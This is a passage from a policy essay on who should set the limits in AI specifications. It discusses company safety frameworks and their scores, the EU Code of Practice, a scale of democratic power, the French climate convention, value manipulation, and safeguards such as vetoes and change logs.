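After that, the operator can amend the text, for instance from four hours to six. It can also change the rule's effect without changing the text. Suppose it asks the 4,000 households on the medical register to renew their registration every year, perhaps only to keep the list accurate, and 1,000 of them miss the letter. The rule now protects 3,000 households, but a log of changes to the text would not record this. Engineers should therefore rerun the same test cases after any change to the text, model or data, and publish every verdict that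 changes.

### How AI companies set their limits

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which are their own policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed these companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

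The team at SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them. One criterion is whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it sets its risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators on it |
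|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Google DeepMind received its 10% for referring to research and to information shared through industry forums. Neither involves consulting the public or a regulator, so even this score seems generous.

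None of the companies combined a severity of harm with a probability. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI specified thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These definitions of harm are fairly exact, but without a probability a verifier would have no limit to check.

The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, so a company may do more in private, or less than it promises. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Still, these limitations do not easily explain the zeros for consultation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public how chatbots should behave, but that is a different question from how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

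### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also leaves this choice to the companies. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A company that signs must define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and the company must add a safety margin. It may release the model only if the risks meet these criteria.

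Companies must also describe whether and how outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to go ahead. A company could apparently comply by saying that outsiders have no influence. The code mentions surveys and community consultations as optional ways to learn about a model's effects, not to set the criteria. It would still allow a company to adopt a limit chosen by a citizens' assembly.

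The code is stronger on records. Once a model is on the market, a company must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are signs that the framework no longer works. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these rules, receives the full text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep detailed records for at least ten years.

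The public gets much less. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies only have to publish summaries, and only under limited conditions. Like Koessler and colleagues, it sees value in limits that companies set in advance. But setting limits in advance gives the public no more say over the original number.

California, by contrast, has a state law that requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, as Stelling and colleagues report. This makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one, unless the law also specifies how precise a framework must be.

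*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, AI Now Institute, 2025) objects to developers setting thresholds at all. It argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to democratic institutions, and have used talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker standards. Its main concern is military AI. It cites Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

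Starr didn't quite keep to this, since he recommended an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power. But recommending a limit is different from imposing one, and on that point the objection is persuasive. A developer knows its model best, which qualifies it to estimate the risk, but it also earns money from releasing the model. It is harder to say which democratic body should decide instead when people use the model in a hundred countries.

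### Grading how much power a process has

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a six-level scale for how much power an organisation has handed over. In the paper, the "unilateral authority" is the body, such as a company or government, that would otherwise decide alone. The table applies the scale to the invented grid.

| Level | What the democratic process can do | Example |
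|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The operator chooses the outage limit |
| 1 | Inform the decision | An assembly asks for shorter outages, and the operator decides what that means |
| 2 | Specify a decision that takes effect by default | The assembly sets four hours in any 24, and the operator can amend or veto this only under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Bind the authority | The operator must adopt the limit if it is feasible and within the assembly's remit |
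| 4 | Start automatically | A new assembly with binding powers meets whenever the operator replaces the controller |
| 5 | Govern the process itself | A system of checks and balances, outside the operator's control, decides when and how assemblies meet |

At Level 2 and above, somebody must be able to implement the output directly. "No household should go without power for long" stays at Level 1, even if the operator sincerely promises to obey it, because the operator has to decide what it means. An exact answer gives participants more power and gives the verifier something to check.

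Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because an authority may bind itself to a bad decision if the process is uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. They therefore add 13 dimensions for judging whether a process is good enough for its level. Six concern the quality of the process, including whether participants are informed and whether outsiders can verify what happened. Three concern the authority's ability and commitment to carry out the decision, and four concern public trust. Assessors record their findings on a "system card" and judge the highest level the process is good enough for.

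The paper rates Anthropic's public constitution at Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the statements. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, is at Level 4, though Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform the company's decisions, which puts them at Level 1. (Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta.) One number is not enough to assess these bodies, since the Oversight Board has more power than the forums but is less representative.

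It makes sense to grade each point of control over a specification separately. If the operator must adopt the assembly's limit but also builds the world model, the assembly has Level 3 power over the limit's wording but no power over what the words refer to.

### The French climate convention after the handover

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how a strong mandate can weaken after participants go home. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. CESE, the advisory council that organised the convention, reports in *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat a rendu ses propositions* (2020) that 150 people chosen by lottery worked for more than eight months. Their 460-page report contained 149 measures (Carnegie Endowment, 2020).

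Macron at first accepted all but three of the measures, but many of them changed as the government drafted laws and budgets. In one example from Réseau Action Climat, a network of climate campaigners, Parliament voted during a budget debate to raise a tax-free allowance for sustainable commuting from €400 to €500. The convention had mainly asked to extend the allowance to employees generally, as it then reached fewer than 1% of them.

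Some changes may have been improvements. The members had asked for a carbon score on all consumer products and services. The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021), a table in which the convention's advisers commented on each measure, notes that the government's bill made this score part of a wider environmental label. The advisers saw an advantage in this, because a label for carbon alone might encourage products that harm the environment in other ways.

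How much of the mandate survived depends on how one counts these changes. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations unchanged and another 51% in modified form. Smith described this as nearly 70% "at least partially implemented" in an interview with Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the convention. A Czech diploma thesis, *Nástroje deliberativní demokracie*, examined whether a selection of proposals kept their original intent and found that most had undergone major changes that limited it.

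At a final meeting in February 2021, the members gave the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10, according to Natura Sciences. About 120 of the 150 took part, and their scores for the separate themes ranged from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance. Smith attributes part of the disappointment to the slow pace of legislation, and the members voted years before the count of 71%. But timing doesn't fully explain the gap between their score and that count, because a member who asked for a general allowance and got €100 more for a few people would probably call that a failure, while a researcher could reasonably count it as partial implementation.

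On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, "without filter" sounded like Level 3, but most of what followed looks more like Level 1. The three refusals were at least public and came with reasons that people could dispute, whereas researchers needed years to establish what had happened to the rest. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government responded better to more detailed recommendations, which is encouraging for anyone who wants assemblies to write exact limits. But they found that it preferred incentives to regulation, and a limit in a formal specification is closer to regulation.

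### Sponsored deliberation and manipulated values

The French government at least had to face voters. An AI company that sponsors a deliberation can choose a harmless subject, take credit for listening and ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies should run such processes because they know their systems and can act faster than governments. They also tell companies that this would cost much less than reacting to regulation or losing public trust. A critic could fairly say this gives companies a motive to hold a forum in the hope of avoiding a law. A good way to judge a sponsored process is to ask what the company would have had to do if it had disliked the result, and at Level 1 it would not have had to do anything.

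Sponsors also influence the tools. Weinberg warns that a few AI companies and civic technology firms control the software for large-scale deliberation, and that public bodies often can't audit it because they lack the staff or have given up the right.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers any AI system that follows society's combined values. Such a system depends on three choices: whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers can bias the result by counting only their allies, asking loaded questions or drawing voting districts to suit themselves. They can also try several ethically defensible methods and pick the one that gives the answer they want. Because each method would pass an ethical review, reviewers could detect this only from a record of the methods the designers tried and dropped.

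Outsiders can also interfere by hacking the system, pressuring its designers or changing who is left to be counted. Baum's most extreme example is a country that wipes out a rival so that a powerful AI system will follow only the survivors' values. The shrinking medical register also changes who is counted, in a more mundane way.

Baum defines manipulation very broadly, as any action that moves the result in the direction someone wants. This includes ethics teaching and honest persuasion, so a process can't just ban it. He concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, and that they can't derive it from the public's combined values without circular reasoning. This is correct, but publishing their choices in advance and letting opponents inspect them would prevent many of the cruder abuses, even if people never agree on such a standard.

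### The case for a veto

Participants can also be wrong, and a binding mistake could kill people. Suppose the assembly forbids the controller from disconnecting any district with a household on the medical register. Every district has one, so in a severe shortage the controller can't reduce demand, the whole grid fails, and all 4,000 households lose power. An assembly might miss this problem, though an engineer would see it immediately.

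Experts and public institutions have a good claim to a veto. A regulator answers to courts and elected politicians and will still exist when something goes wrong, while an assembly breaks up after its last session. A veto can also block a result that an organised campaign has captured, or a danger that participants had no chance to judge, as when OpenAI refused to allow more political content for specific audiences.

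This justifies a limited veto. At Level 2, the authority must set the procedure or the grounds in advance. The grid's regulator could refuse a clause if no controller can satisfy it together with the others, or if it creates a danger that the assembly never considered. The regulator would publish its reasons and return the clause to the assembly, which would write the replacement. An operator that profits from a looser limit should not hold the veto.

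Letting experts make limits stricter but never looser works for a single limit. In a shortage, though, stricter protection for one district can mean longer outages in another, so a change that only tightens limits can still leave some people worse off.

### Comparing the safeguards

Each of the main safeguards catches a different kind of problem, and people have tried most of them at least in part.

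| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drafters | wording that favours the sponsor | the drafters' own values and mistakes | partly, in France, where lawyers helped to write the measures |
| Two teams formalising separately | words with more than one meaning | a misreading that both teams share | one related step at Anthropic, where three people merged similar statements separately |
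| Published change logs | later weakening of the text | changes to the model or data | some company frameworks; the EU code requires logs but not their publication |
| Participants' right to reject | wording that people recognise as wrong | consequences they can't foresee | the French convention and the public vote in Chain of Alignment |
| Scheduled revision | outdated limits | harm between revisions | yearly reviews under the EU code, which companies carry out themselves |

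Drafters' independence is hard to achieve because someone has to choose and pay them. Outside help can also make it unclear who wrote what. Giraudet et al., in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, observed the French convention and ask whether input from its steering bodies undermined the citizens' accountability for the result. The citizens did have the final say on the report. CESE's *Revoir la dernière session de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) describes how they reread, amended and formally adopted it over three days. They also voted down a proposal for a 28-hour working week.

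Having two teams formalise the same text is probably the most promising safeguard that the public-input projects have not properly tried. Each team would turn the assembly's answers into logic without seeing the other's work. A solver would then search for a case that one version permits and the other forbids, and the assembly would decide that case. Suppose each team misreads two of 20 clauses. If their mistakes are independent, both teams would misread the same clause 0.2 times on average. If half of each team's mistakes come from sentences that mislead both teams in the same way, about one misread clause would go undetected. Teams that use the same AI model for drafting would be especially likely to share mistakes.

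Change logs take little work to keep, and their absence causes confusion. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework once described a dangerous acceleration of AI research as "substantially accelerating", with a doubling as the example. The next version kept the phrase but dropped the example. xAI replaced several firm commitments with "may". Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they reflect new knowledge or weaker standards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, arguably a bigger change, but published its reasons at length. A log gives critics stated reasons to respond to, though it doesn't prevent a company from weakening a promise.

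Revision dates also help participants, who can accept a limit they are unsure about if they know when they can change it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with faster emergency updates only in very rare cases. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

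A revision date also needs a rule for what happens if nobody agrees on a new text. If the old specification continues, an operator that likes it can delay the next assembly for years. If it expires and the human control room has to take over, the operator has a strong reason to convene the assembly on time, but the assembly's members could use the deadline to demand almost anything. Letting the regulator grant one short extension, with a public explanation, would limit both the operator's ability to delay and the members' leverage.
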